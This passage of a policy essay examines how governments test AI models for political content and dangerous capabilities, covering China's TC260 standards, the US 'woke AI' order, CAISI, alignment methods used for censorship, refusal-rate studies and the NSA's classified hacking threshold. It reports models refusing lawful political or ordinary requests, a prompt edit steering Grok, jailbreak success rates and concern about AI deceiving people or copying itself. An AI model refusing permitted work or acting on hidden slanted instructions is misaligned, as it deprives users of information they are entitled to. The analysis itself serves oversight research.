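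The company writes the questions, runs the tests and judges the answers. It may hire an outside assessor, but Bit Wise reported in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that almost nobody had done so. Under TC260-003, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality must all sign the report, which gives named people a personal reason to be cautious. The tests use plain questions and answers and don't require anyone to try tricking the model, though officials may do so in their own tests. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) also examined how well models resist such tricks.

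A company that needs the regulator's acceptance can hardly treat the regulator's figures as optional, even those given only for reference. The 90% pass rate is in the main text of the 2025 standard, while the two refusal rates are now in an appendix marked "for reference". Bit Wise described the 2024 draft as a recommended standard with no legal force of its own. In its introduction to the final version, CSET doubts that the state can enforce the stricter provisions while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. But *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) describes the rules formalised in November 2025 as including an ideological test that chatbots must pass before going public.

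### Why press reports give larger numbers

In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether their models gave safe answers, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the models should decline to answer. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) quotes the passage. These figures are at least ten times the minimums in the standards. TC260-003 had come out five months before the article, so an earlier, stricter rule cannot explain the gap.

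Most of the gap is probably the difference between the written minimum and what officials accept. Bit Wise cites NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, as saying that provincial offices often demand more than the standard. NetEase advised clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 general questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. A large difference still remains. Companies may have counted questions in several languages or questions added through monthly updates, but the newspaper relied on unnamed sources and did not explain the total. Ball and Hackemann repeat the figures from the same article, so they do not independently confirm them. The safest reading is that the legal texts require at least 2,000 general questions and that some companies in 2024 prepared many more.

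Language Log also carries a few test questions written at Fudan University, which a reader had copied from the Financial Times. One asks how to criticise a large Asian country's economic policies for hindering the market, and another asks how to express support for Hong Kong's autonomy through a political seminar. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* reports that a Fudan laboratory gave the chatbot of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4%, against 7.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. These scores measure agreement with a political answer key rather than what most people outside China would call safety.

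### Ordinary safety in the Chinese rules

Besides censorship, the standards include security, privacy and child-protection rules, most of which would be uncontroversial in a democracy. The 2025 standard requires companies to inspect models for backdoors, audit their software for vulnerabilities and keep training systems separate from those serving the public. Companies need consent before they train on personal information, and users must be able to opt out of training on their conversations within four clicks of the main screen. Parents must be able to limit their children's use. Services for hospitals, banks and critical infrastructure need protection suited to the risk.

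This mixture makes the system harder to oppose, because a company that objects to the political questions is objecting to a safety standard that also protects children. The language adds to the problem, since the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, as CSET's translator notes. The Strategist's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025), which summarises research by an Australian think tank, goes further and argues that the Chinese government's definition of AI safety puts the regime's security above human wellbeing.

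The standards are weakest on the dangers that frontier testing is supposed to find. TC260-003 told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but it included no tests for these dangers. Bit Wise notes that the draft national standard dropped the reference, and the final list of 31 risks does not mention these capabilities. A model could therefore meet every published pass rate without anyone measuring whether it can hack into a power company's systems.

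The numerical thresholds in the 2025 standard count acceptable answers rather than measure capabilities. They do show that regulators are willing to set numbers, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats them as a sign that regulators are also willing to impose capability-based standards. A separate roadmap for future standards is better evidence of official interest in capabilities. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in the roadmap about misuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. China could add capability tests to the existing filing procedure fairly easily, since officials already get access to models before launch.

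Many services have launched despite the procedure. By August 2024, 190 models had completed the filing. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 services at the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of newly filed services, gives a total of 1,245 by 31 October 2026. Local offices had registered another 955 applications that use models already filed. These figures don't give a pass rate, because the regulator publishes only successes and a company that falls short can keep trying. The growth suggests that a state can run political tests without stopping its AI industry, so the economic cost may do little to deter a government tempted by China's approach.

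Other governments are interested in similar control. Ball and Hackemann cite reports of state intervention, or attempts to build models that follow the government's agenda, in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran. They also point out that such control may require little new law, because a state that already requires developers to prevent "harmful content" can broaden the term in the name of national security.

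### The American order against "woke AI"

The United States instead judges what models say through federal purchasing rules. In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order restricting which large language models (the kind behind chatbots) federal agencies may buy. The order argues that ideological bias can distort a model's output, and it calls diversity, equity and inclusion one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies behind such bias.

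The order sets two conditions. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry. AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) summarises the second, "ideological neutrality", as a duty on developers not to intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs. The order acknowledges technical limits and allows exceptions for national security systems.

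These conditions govern federal purchasing. A company whose model fails them can still sell it to everyone else, which is a large difference from China. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the order's statement that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to obtain basic documents from the seller, such as its acceptable use policy and a description of the model. Agencies also need a way for staff to report answers that break the principles. The guidance relies on disclosure and complaints and sets no national question bank or pass rate. That makes it less intrusive than the Chinese standards but leaves more to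 each agency's judgment.

Supporters of the order have a reasonable starting point. A government has to choose which software its staff use, and taxpayers have an interest in that software giving accurate answers. An agency that bought a model secretly tuned to favour one party would fail in its duty. The order also permits ideological judgments that the user asks for or can readily see, so it mainly targets hidden slant.

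The strongest objection is that the order violates the neutrality it demands. It singles out one set of ideas, associated with the president's opponents, and names no ideology of his own side. At the signing, Trump called on companies to reject "poisonous Marxism". An official who then read the contract terms would know which kind of bias the White House wanted found. Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) adds that the government buys so much that its conditions could affect the whole industry. Adjusting one model for everybody may be cheaper for a developer than maintaining a special version for Washington. Someone who discussed the order's effect on free speech with Route Fifty asked for anonymity for fear of retribution, which suggests that the pressure extended beyond contracts.

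The two principles can also conflict. If the parties disagree about a factual question and one of them is right, a truthful answer will favour that party and a perfectly balanced answer will mislead. Somebody then has to decide whether the question is factual or ideological, and that person effectively decides which answer passes the test.

A government can measure one form of bias without settling such questions. Testers could ask a model to write critical articles about two comparable politicians from different parties, repeat this for hundreds of pairs, and compare how often the model refuses for each party. A large gap would be evidence of unequal treatment, whichever party it favoured. The choice of pairs could be manipulated, so both parties should help choose them, and the test doesn't measure whether the articles are true. But it would be a much safer basis for a contract than an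 official's opinion of whether a model is "woke".

### CAISI's test for Communist Party narratives

American officials have also run a content test on foreign models. In the AI action plan it published on the day of the order, the White House asked CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. In September 2025, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. The same evaluation covered technical performance and security.

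This information is useful to a library or foreign ministry choosing a chatbot, particularly since Chinese law requires models to support the party's position. CAISI published a comparison and did not block any models. But an agency that tests for hacking ability had now also built tools for scoring political statements, and a later administration could replace the list of Chinese narratives with claims made by its domestic critics. A test for only one government's propaganda also cannot show whether American models repeat the US government's.

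CAISI could reduce both problems by publishing the questions and scoring rules and by including misleading claims from several governments, including its own. It would be better to give the work to an office with no role in pre-release review, so that developers don't have to wonder whether their models' political answers will affect their security tests. The Strategist recommends purchasing rules that exclude politically filtered models, which would need similar care. Its proposal to require disclosure of hidden filters is easier to apply fairly, because an inspector can establish that a filter exists without deciding whether the opinions it removes are correct.

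### Where capability and content overlap

Researchers can measure a model's ability to persuade people without a list of correct answers. They ask volunteers for their opinion on a proposal, have some talk to the model and others to a trained human campaigner, and then ask again. But the result does not distinguish honest argument from deception. A model that changed minds by explaining a tax accurately could score as high as one that invented figures. If a law treated a high score as dangerous in itself, an official could use the law against any model that argued well.

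A test for extremism might measure whether a model can help someone plan a bombing or whether it expresses sympathy for an extremist movement. The first is a capability, and specialists can judge whether the model's instructions would work. The second depends on a list of extremist movements, which the government usually writes. In 2021, a Russian court declared the organisations of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny extremist. Under a test based on such a list, a model that expressed sympathy for them could have passed before the ruling and failed after it with the same answers.

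Falsehoods about elections are easier to divide into those a regulator can reasonably test for and those it can't. The date of the vote, the location of a polling station and the documents a voter must bring are matters of public record, so a regulator can reasonably test whether a chatbot gets them right, provided that an independent electoral commission supplies the answers. Testing what a chatbot says about whether an election was stolen is harder to justify, because a government that had stolen it would have the strongest motive to demand the test and could least be trusted to decide the correct answer.

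One way to check a proposed test is to imagine that the opposition's experts run it from the same written instructions. If they would score a model differently from the government's experts, the test depends on political judgment and should not be used to decide whether a model can be released. The hacking range and questions about polling stations pass this check, but questions about a nation's image fail it. Legislators can then put the tests that pass into a closed list, much as Anthropic's proposal for a federal law is limited to four kinds of risk, and require a new vote to extend the list.

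### Redrafting a clause on political manipulation

Suppose a bill contains this sentence:

> No developer may release a model that presents a significant risk of harmful political manipulation.

Its sponsor has in mind a foreign agency running thousands of false accounts. A hostile official who wanted to stop a model before an election could read the wording differently. He could call a question about petrol prices "political" if prices are an election issue, and an answer "manipulation" if it changes a reader's mind. He could call the answer "harmful" if it weakens confidence in the government, which is close to the Chinese offence of harming the national image. "Significant risk" requires no measurement. The official could have his staff ask the model for a leaflet attacking the finance minister and present the leaflet as evidence. Almost any capable model would write one, so he could choose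 which developer to punish.

Adding the word "seriously" before "harmful", or a promise to respect free speech, would leave him with the same discretion. The drafter has to identify the conduct that makes the foreign operation dangerous. Campaigns and newspapers try to change minds all the time. A network of false accounts is different because it deceives people about who is speaking and how many speakers there are. A model's ability to run such a network can be the subject of a test:

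> The evaluator shall measure whether a model can, without human help, run a network of accounts that pose as unconnected people. The test shall take place on a closed copy of a social platform, in an invented country with two invented parties, and the evaluator shall run it 20 times for each party. A model reaches the threshold if, in at least half of all runs, 100 accounts remain active for seven days despite the platform's usual detection tools, at less than a tenth of the cost of a skilled human team. The evaluator shall not score the truth, viewpoint or tone of any message. The agency shall apply the same test to every frontier model and publish the method and results, withholding only details that would materially help an attacker.

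The numbers are placeholders, and a real agency would need trials with existing models and human teams before setting them. The invented country keeps current politicians out of the test. Running the test for both parties would expose a model that helps one side and refuses the other, or an evaluator who had made one side's task easier. The comparison with a human team matters because people can already run false accounts without AI, and the law should address how much cheaper or easier a model makes it.

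A hostile official could still abuse this version by weakening the detection tools until every model reached the threshold, or by setting the cost figure so high that the comparison meant nothing. But either change would affect every developer, including those he favoured, so he could no longer fail a single company over a leaflet. Outsiders could also see the change in the published method. To keep these protections, the law should fix the threshold for a set period and require public notice before the agency changes it.

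The redraft covers less than the original sentence appeared to. It would not catch a developer who secretly slants a model towards a candidate, a problem that lawmakers should address by requiring disclosure of hidden instructions and paired tests of the kind described above. It would also not catch a chatbot that gradually talks one lonely user into a conspiracy theory. That harm is much harder to measure, and a legislature that cannot yet describe a fair test for it would do better to fund research than to let an agency ban releases on suspicion.

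## How methods for making models safe are used for censorship

A government that dislikes a model's answers can change them with alignment methods, which AI developers have already built to shape a model's behaviour to chosen rules or preferences. Ball and Hackemann mainly argue that these methods serve whoever sets the rules, whether that is a government or a company that is not accountable to anyone for its models' politics.

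Put so generally, the claim is hard to dispute, since much the same is true of a printing press. Someone designing an oversight regime needs to know how easily a censor could use each method and whether outsiders would notice. Ball and Hackemann divide the methods into three stages and compare what each requires:

| | Filtering of training data | Training on preferences or principles | Controls while the model runs |
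|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The original training process | The model's parameters | The running service |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

### Filtering the training data

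A language model first learns from an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. Developers clean this text by removing duplicates, personal information and pornography. The simplest filters count forbidden words or block whole websites. More advanced filters use another model to judge each document, so they can remove documents that express a certain viewpoint as well as those that mention a certain name. A model cannot report an event it never read about unless somebody supplies the information later. But anyone who wants to revise the filter has to train the model again from the start.

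Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese engineers remove "problematic" material from training data. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has also developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Filtering can also be used against propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing Russian state propaganda from a model's training data, partly because one pro-Kremlin network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into AI models. This is also a political choice, but the developers explained it publicly, so others can dispute it.

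A state can also shape a model without access to its developer, by filling the web with its own text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) searched a public collection of Chinese training text for long passages that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. It found matches in 3.1 million documents (1.64% of the total), about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share reached almost 24%.

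To test whether scripted news articles change a model's answers, researchers gave Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, extra training on 6,400 of them. Its answers in Chinese were then more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The researchers also asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Research assistants who didn't know which answer was which judged the answer given in Chinese more favourable to the government in 75% of pairs, compared with about half for questions unrelated to China.

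The Llama experiment shows that state media in training data can slant a model's output, but nobody outside the large companies knows how closely the experiment resembles the way they train their models. The evidence from commercial models is weaker because other differences between Chinese and English text could contribute to the slant. Messing, one of the co-authors, later found that newer models reproduce state-media phrases at higher rates, although a model can memorize a phrase without adopting the view it expresses. Small languages may be especially exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

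### Training on preferences or written principles

After the first stage of training, developers teach the model how to respond to people. In the most common method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the main model until its answers score well. A developer with a political aim could recruit only sympathetic raters and tell them what to prefer. Other methods replace many of the raters with written principles, which a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. The developer can then change the model's politics by doing little more than editing the principles and repeating this training.

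These methods alter the model's parameters, so every copy of the model includes the change. The change is shallower than filtering because the model usually keeps the underlying knowledge, which further training can recover.

In September 2025, the Chinese technology company Huawei and Zhejiang University presented DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a modified version of DeepSeek's open model R1. Baptista of Reuters reported that Huawei had used 1,000 of its own AI chips and called the model "nearly 100% successful" at preventing politically sensitive discussion. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that DeepSeek had no apparent involvement. An outside organisation can therefore add censorship to an open-weight model without its developer's help.

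Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*, reports that the new model forbids politically sensitive content along with toxic speech and incitement to crime. According to Huawei, the model blocked only a little over 40% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Even so, the restrictions would affect the many users who never try to get around them.

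### Controls while the model runs

Developers can also leave the model as it is and control the service around it. They usually put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, at the start of every conversation. They may also add classifiers, which are separate programs that read the question or the answer and block anything forbidden. A company can change a system prompt in minutes at almost no cost.

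In 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards the subject. Ball and Hackemann describe this as a deliberate effort to promote Musk's politics, and Musk had publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked. But a New York Times report that they cite attributes the South African episode to a change by an employee. The episode is therefore better evidence that a single edit can redirect a chatbot than that Musk ordered the edit. A later instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led Grok to give antisemitic answers and praise Hitler. Both changes were made after Grok's release, so testing before release could not have caught them.

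Censorship by classifiers can be easier to see. Financial Times journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Ball and Hackemann infer that the finished answer had triggered a filter. If the filter had acted before the text appeared, the user would have seen only the refusal.

Filters of this kind can be crude. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the drinks company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, refused six questions about Nintendo for no apparent political reason. Such refusals were rare, at 0.08% of attempts with Chinese models, and Kimi stopped refusing when the researchers used a different provider.

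### What researchers have measured

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. Many concerned protests, dissidents and other subjects that China was known to have censored. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

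Differences in training text or capability seem insufficient to explain the Chinese models' refusals. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much larger than the gap between the two languages, and it shrank on less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model based on a version from before the 2023 regulation, also had the lowest refusal rate of the four. These findings don't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

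Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, reported a much lower figure for DeepSeek-R1. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that China had censored, and 12 requests (1.9%) produced an error or a blank reply. The two results are compatible because the questions differed and Pan and Xu also counted polite refusals. Qiu and colleagues then compared the model's answers with the reasoning it displayed first. In 72 cases, about 11%, the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of the topic's key words. This measure is rough because an answer could use synonyms, but none of 20 unrelated topics produced the same pattern.

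Western companies' models also refuse political questions, and a company's caution can lead to refusal rates similar to those caused by government censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with questions about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. About 3.3% of the responses were refusals. Two Russian models refused most often in Russian, while DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused most often about Chinese figures. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, had the highest refusal rate of the Western models and refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries.

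Noels and colleagues also looked for silent omissions, such as when one model left out a crime that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Baidu's model seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but omitted a good deal about them. This method is less reliable because most of the models were Western, so a model could count as censored for disagreeing with a Western consensus.

Slanted answers may be replacing refusals. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tested several generations of Qwen on 16 critical questions in Chinese. A model from April 2025 refused four of them, and two models from February 2026 refused none. On a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (party propaganda), the average score of the answers rose from 4.83 to 5, while matched questions about Western events scored about 1. A test that counted only refusals would have rated the newer models as less censored. The sample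 was tiny and another AI model scored the answers, so the numbers are only indicative.

The best-controlled study, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the cities and the name of the government. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the activity was in China than when it was abroad or in an invented place. General caution cannot explain why they would help with a request set in Atlanta but refuse the same request set in Beijing. They also refused requests to help organise people more often than requests to help express an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. The comparison between American and Chinese models was inconclusive, because the difference was not statistically significant and disappeared when the researchers left out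 two American models.

### Three replies

Governments can ban models they dislike, but a ban deprives a country of everything useful those models can do. Alignment methods let a government keep a model's programming help and remove its discussion of protests. China uses both approaches, keeping out Western models and shaping domestic ones. A ban also applies only within the country that imposes it, whereas Liu and colleagues point out that restrictions trained into a model's parameters remain in every copy, including copies used in other countries.

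Constitutions offer more protection, at least where courts are independent. American courts would probably strike down a law that required developers to remove particular political opinions from their models. Ball and Hackemann note, however, that the First Amendment may protect a company that slants its own model. Governments can also pressure developers without giving a direct order, as the American purchasing rules on "woke AI" do. A testing law should therefore state that the agency may not order changes to a model's political answers, so that developers don't have to rely on a long constitutional case.

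The third reply is that the danger is serious enough to justify stopping alignment research. On a libertarian view, adults should be able to get the information they ask for, and jailbreaks are a kind of insurance against censorship, much like software for getting around internet blocks. Ball and Hackemann reject a halt because it would leave real harms unaddressed. They cite suicides linked to chatbots, help for criminals and terrorists, and the growing danger from systems that act with little supervision.

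They are right, and a halt would do little to hinder censors anyway, since keyword filters and hidden instructions are already cheap and well understood. Further progress is harder to judge, because a more accurate classifier would block fewer innocent questions about Nintendo, which would be good for users but would also make political filtering easier to tolerate. Researchers probably can't provide that benefit to users without also helping censors.

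### Remedies and their gaps

Ball and Hackemann want developers to disclose their rules for a model's behaviour, along with their methods and data, at least to independent auditors. This would help most with controls that change after release. If xAI had been required to publish every revision of Grok's instructions immediately, outsiders could have linked changes in its answers to changes in the instructions. But published rules cannot reveal a slant that nobody wrote down, such as the one that Waight and colleagues traced to state media. A developer could also publish one set of rules and train on another. And disclosure does little to restrain a government that is willing to censor openly, as China's published rules show.

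Censorship benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models, can work without the developer's cooperation. Ball and Hackemann complain that most existing ones cover a single country or place answers on a left–right scale, and they want tests that cover many countries and detect authoritarian tendencies. The measurements so far suggest several other requirements:

- **Slant and omission.** In 40,800 tests on restricted books, *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) found refusals in only 0.07% of cases, while the models adjusted their warnings and hedging to the type of book.
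- **Several languages.** CAISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.
- **Enough questions.** Frank's first trial, with eight questions, gave the model Kimi-K2 an 88-point gap between Chinese and Western subjects. With 32 questions the gap fell to nine points.
- **The exact model and service that people use.** *R1dacted* (2025) took 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 had censored and found that its sister model V3 censored only about 13% of them.

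Developers can also train a model to do well on a fixed set of questions. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will assist foreign propaganda campaigns, adds new claims every week to stay useful. Even a good benchmark would miss a slant that a company switched on just before an election or showed only to certain users. Somebody must also decide which answers are slanted, as with any content test, though paired requests like those of Liu and colleagues reduce the problem. The people running such tests need protection too, and The Strategist recommends shielding researchers, journalists and auditors from lawsuits and threats.

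The last remedy is to give people a choice of models. Ball and Hackemann compare AI with journalism, where no newspaper is neutral but readers can consult several. Noels and colleagues also prefer a variety of regional and ideological models to strict regulation. Variety doesn't help people whose government bans the alternatives, and it helps others only if they compare answers.

The variety may also be smaller than it looks, since many products share training data or an underlying model. Evidence is mixed on how much censorship passes from one model to the next. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model whose answer was that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a derived model whose answer was that the evidence showed they existed. But *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence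 Agency (MPF), found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official narratives. It also warns that Europeans could encounter those narratives in a chatbot without knowing where its model came from. Requiring products to be labelled with their underlying model would not remove the slant, but buyers would know which test results to look up.

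## Deciding who runs the tests and what they may see

Most people who rely on a test result cannot rerun the test, so they have to trust whoever ran it. Four kinds of body could run the tests: a civilian agency, an intelligence agency, a regulator like the European Union's AI Office, or a private evaluator. All of them need staff who understand the models, and all must be able to give bad news to both the government in power and the developer. The ratings below are rough judgments about existing bodies.

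| Tester | Expertise | Independence from the executive | Independence from developers | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency (CAISI, AI Security Institute) | High, but few staff for the work | Low | Fairly high, though weaker where access is voluntary | High while ministers allow it |
| Intelligence agency (NSA) | Very high on hacking, narrow elsewhere | Low | High | Very low |
| European regulator (AI Office) | Moderate, with power to appoint experts | Low within the Commission, higher from national governments | High | Public rules, confidential files |
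| Private evaluator | High in its speciality | High, unless it needs a government licence | Low if developers choose and pay it | Depends on the contract |

The UK's AI Security Institute published enough about its Zero Energy range for outsiders to list the test's weaknesses. Openness looks less secure in the United States. A June 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) responded to reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The letter doesn't show that the reports were true, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and would find it hard to refuse such an instruction. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a draft bill that would have written CAISI into law, given it $100 million a year, and moved it out of the standards institute that houses it. Those changes would help CAISI keep good staff but would do less to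 protect a finding that the Commerce Secretary disliked.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testers could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. It also points to a weakness in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, which would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. A government could then weaken testing by leaving posts at CAISI unfilled, without repealing any law.

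Private evaluators don't answer to a minister, but they depend on developers for access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association, distinguishes between checking how a developer ran its own tests and applying independent methods to the model. Both are useful, and the first is much cheaper. In the forum's account, developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how thorough the outside review is.

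The argument for having an intelligence agency run the tests is its skill. In May 2026, Defense One (2026) reported that Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, said the government's "real computational brains" were at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking and foreign eavesdropping service. He said it would be "insane" not to give them the most capable hacking tools. He is probably right about the skill, but he was arguing that the NSA should have the models, and testing them is a different job. Because the NSA breaks into foreign networks, it has its own use for a model that hacks well and for any unknown software flaws the model finds. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the agency's deputy director wanted access to every model.

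A civilian tester doesn't necessarily keep intelligence services out, either. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Anthropic's Mythos through the AI Security Institute. A law that gives testing to civilians therefore still needs a rule about whom they may share a model with.

### The NSA's classified threshold

Before the June 2026 order on AI testing, spy agencies and the Commerce Department were reportedly at odds over who should evaluate models, as Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) recounts. The order gave the main decision to the NSA. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, the process is roughly as follows:

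1. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting other officials.
3. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
4. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It also works with the government to select those partners.

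The order does not provide for outside review or a report to Congress. It also creates no right that a developer could enforce in court. Executive orders usually include this limit, but it matters more when the standard is secret.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the NSA covered one company's model but not a rival's, outsiders could not tell whether the first model was better at hacking or its maker had angered the president. The director could dishonestly set the threshold between two models of nearly equal ability, or make an honest mistake in the benchmark that nobody with the skill to notice would ever see.

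Companies can decline to take part in the program but can't decline the designation, as Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, points out in Breaking Defense (2026). The designation imposes no duty by itself, but other officials can use it to identify which companies to watch. In the weeks after the order, the government restricted powerful models anyway.

The framework for using the benchmark is secret too. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only a select group of companies would know the details. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

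Dean Ball's warning about brittle policy made by a small circle of officials applies especially here, because classification makes the circle even smaller. It excludes most of the researchers who could tell the officials that they had measured the wrong thing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said three weeks after the order that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model approved. The government had not yet finished the framework then, so the participating companies may know more now.

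Defenders of secrecy reply, with good reason, that a developer who knows the questions can train its model to do well on them, or badly if a high score brings restrictions. A realistic hacking test may contain working attacks on real software, and publishing those would help attackers. The NSA also knows things about foreign hackers' methods that it could never put in a public test.

The reply justifies hiding the questions, but it's a much weaker reason to hide the threshold. A government could announce that it reviews any model able to break into a hardened company network without help in half its attempts, and keep the test network secret. Some developers might then try to stay just below the threshold, but they would have to do so without seeing the test. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a similar split, in which a public screen tells developers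 whether they face review and the tests themselves are classified. Export controls already use published measures such as processor speed in this way.

The Federation of American Scientists would add outside assessors with security clearances. It proposes federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and don't depend on AI developers for money. These centres would be good at catching honest mistakes, but several of them work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they are less able to resist a political instruction. Someone who answers to Congress should check as well. Cleared staff at the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, could compare the scores of all the tested models and report publicly whether models with similar scores had received the same label.

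The choice of trusted partners needs the same attention. These partners get the strongest models early so that they can secure hospitals, banks and power grids. The federation points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing them. An official could leave out a hospital network because its state's governor had opposed the president. Published criteria, which the federation wants the civilian standards institute to write, would give the network a basis for challenging its exclusion.

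Even a perfect version of this benchmark would cover only hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. Another body would have to test whether a model can help make a pathogen, which is a reason to keep a civilian agency involved in testing even where the NSA leads on cyber.

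### Private verifiers and who pays them

Independent verification organisations are based on "regulatory markets", an idea developed by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In these markets, developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such laws, favours competition among verifiers. It argues that they can improve their methods without waiting for a legislature, and that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice.

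Connecticut has gone furthest. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) creates a pilot, running from July 2027 to June 2030, in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Each applicant proposes the risks it will check, its definition of acceptable risk and the measurements it will use, and explains how it will avoid conflicts of interest. An approved verifier reports to the department every year and must have procedures for reassessing a model that its developer has materially changed.

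The certificate has a small legal effect. If someone sues a developer over an injury or property damage, the developer may show the certificate to the court, as long as the harm falls within the verifier's approved scope. The developer cannot use it against the state's attorney general or a state agency, or if the developer acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a correction that the verifier required. California's SB 813, which failed, would have given certified developers a shield against such lawsuits. Connecticut's version is safer for the public, since a carelessly issued certificate cannot by itself defeat an injured person's claim, but it gives developers less reason to seek certification.

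A hostile government could abuse two phrases in the act. The pilot covers "other harms" besides injury, property damage and privacy, and the commissioner may remove a verifier whose participation "would not be in the public interest". A commissioner who wanted models checked for political slant could approve applicants who offered such checks and remove verifiers who objected to them. The risk is small while certification is optional and brings so little benefit, but it would be much greater under a law that required a certificate for release.

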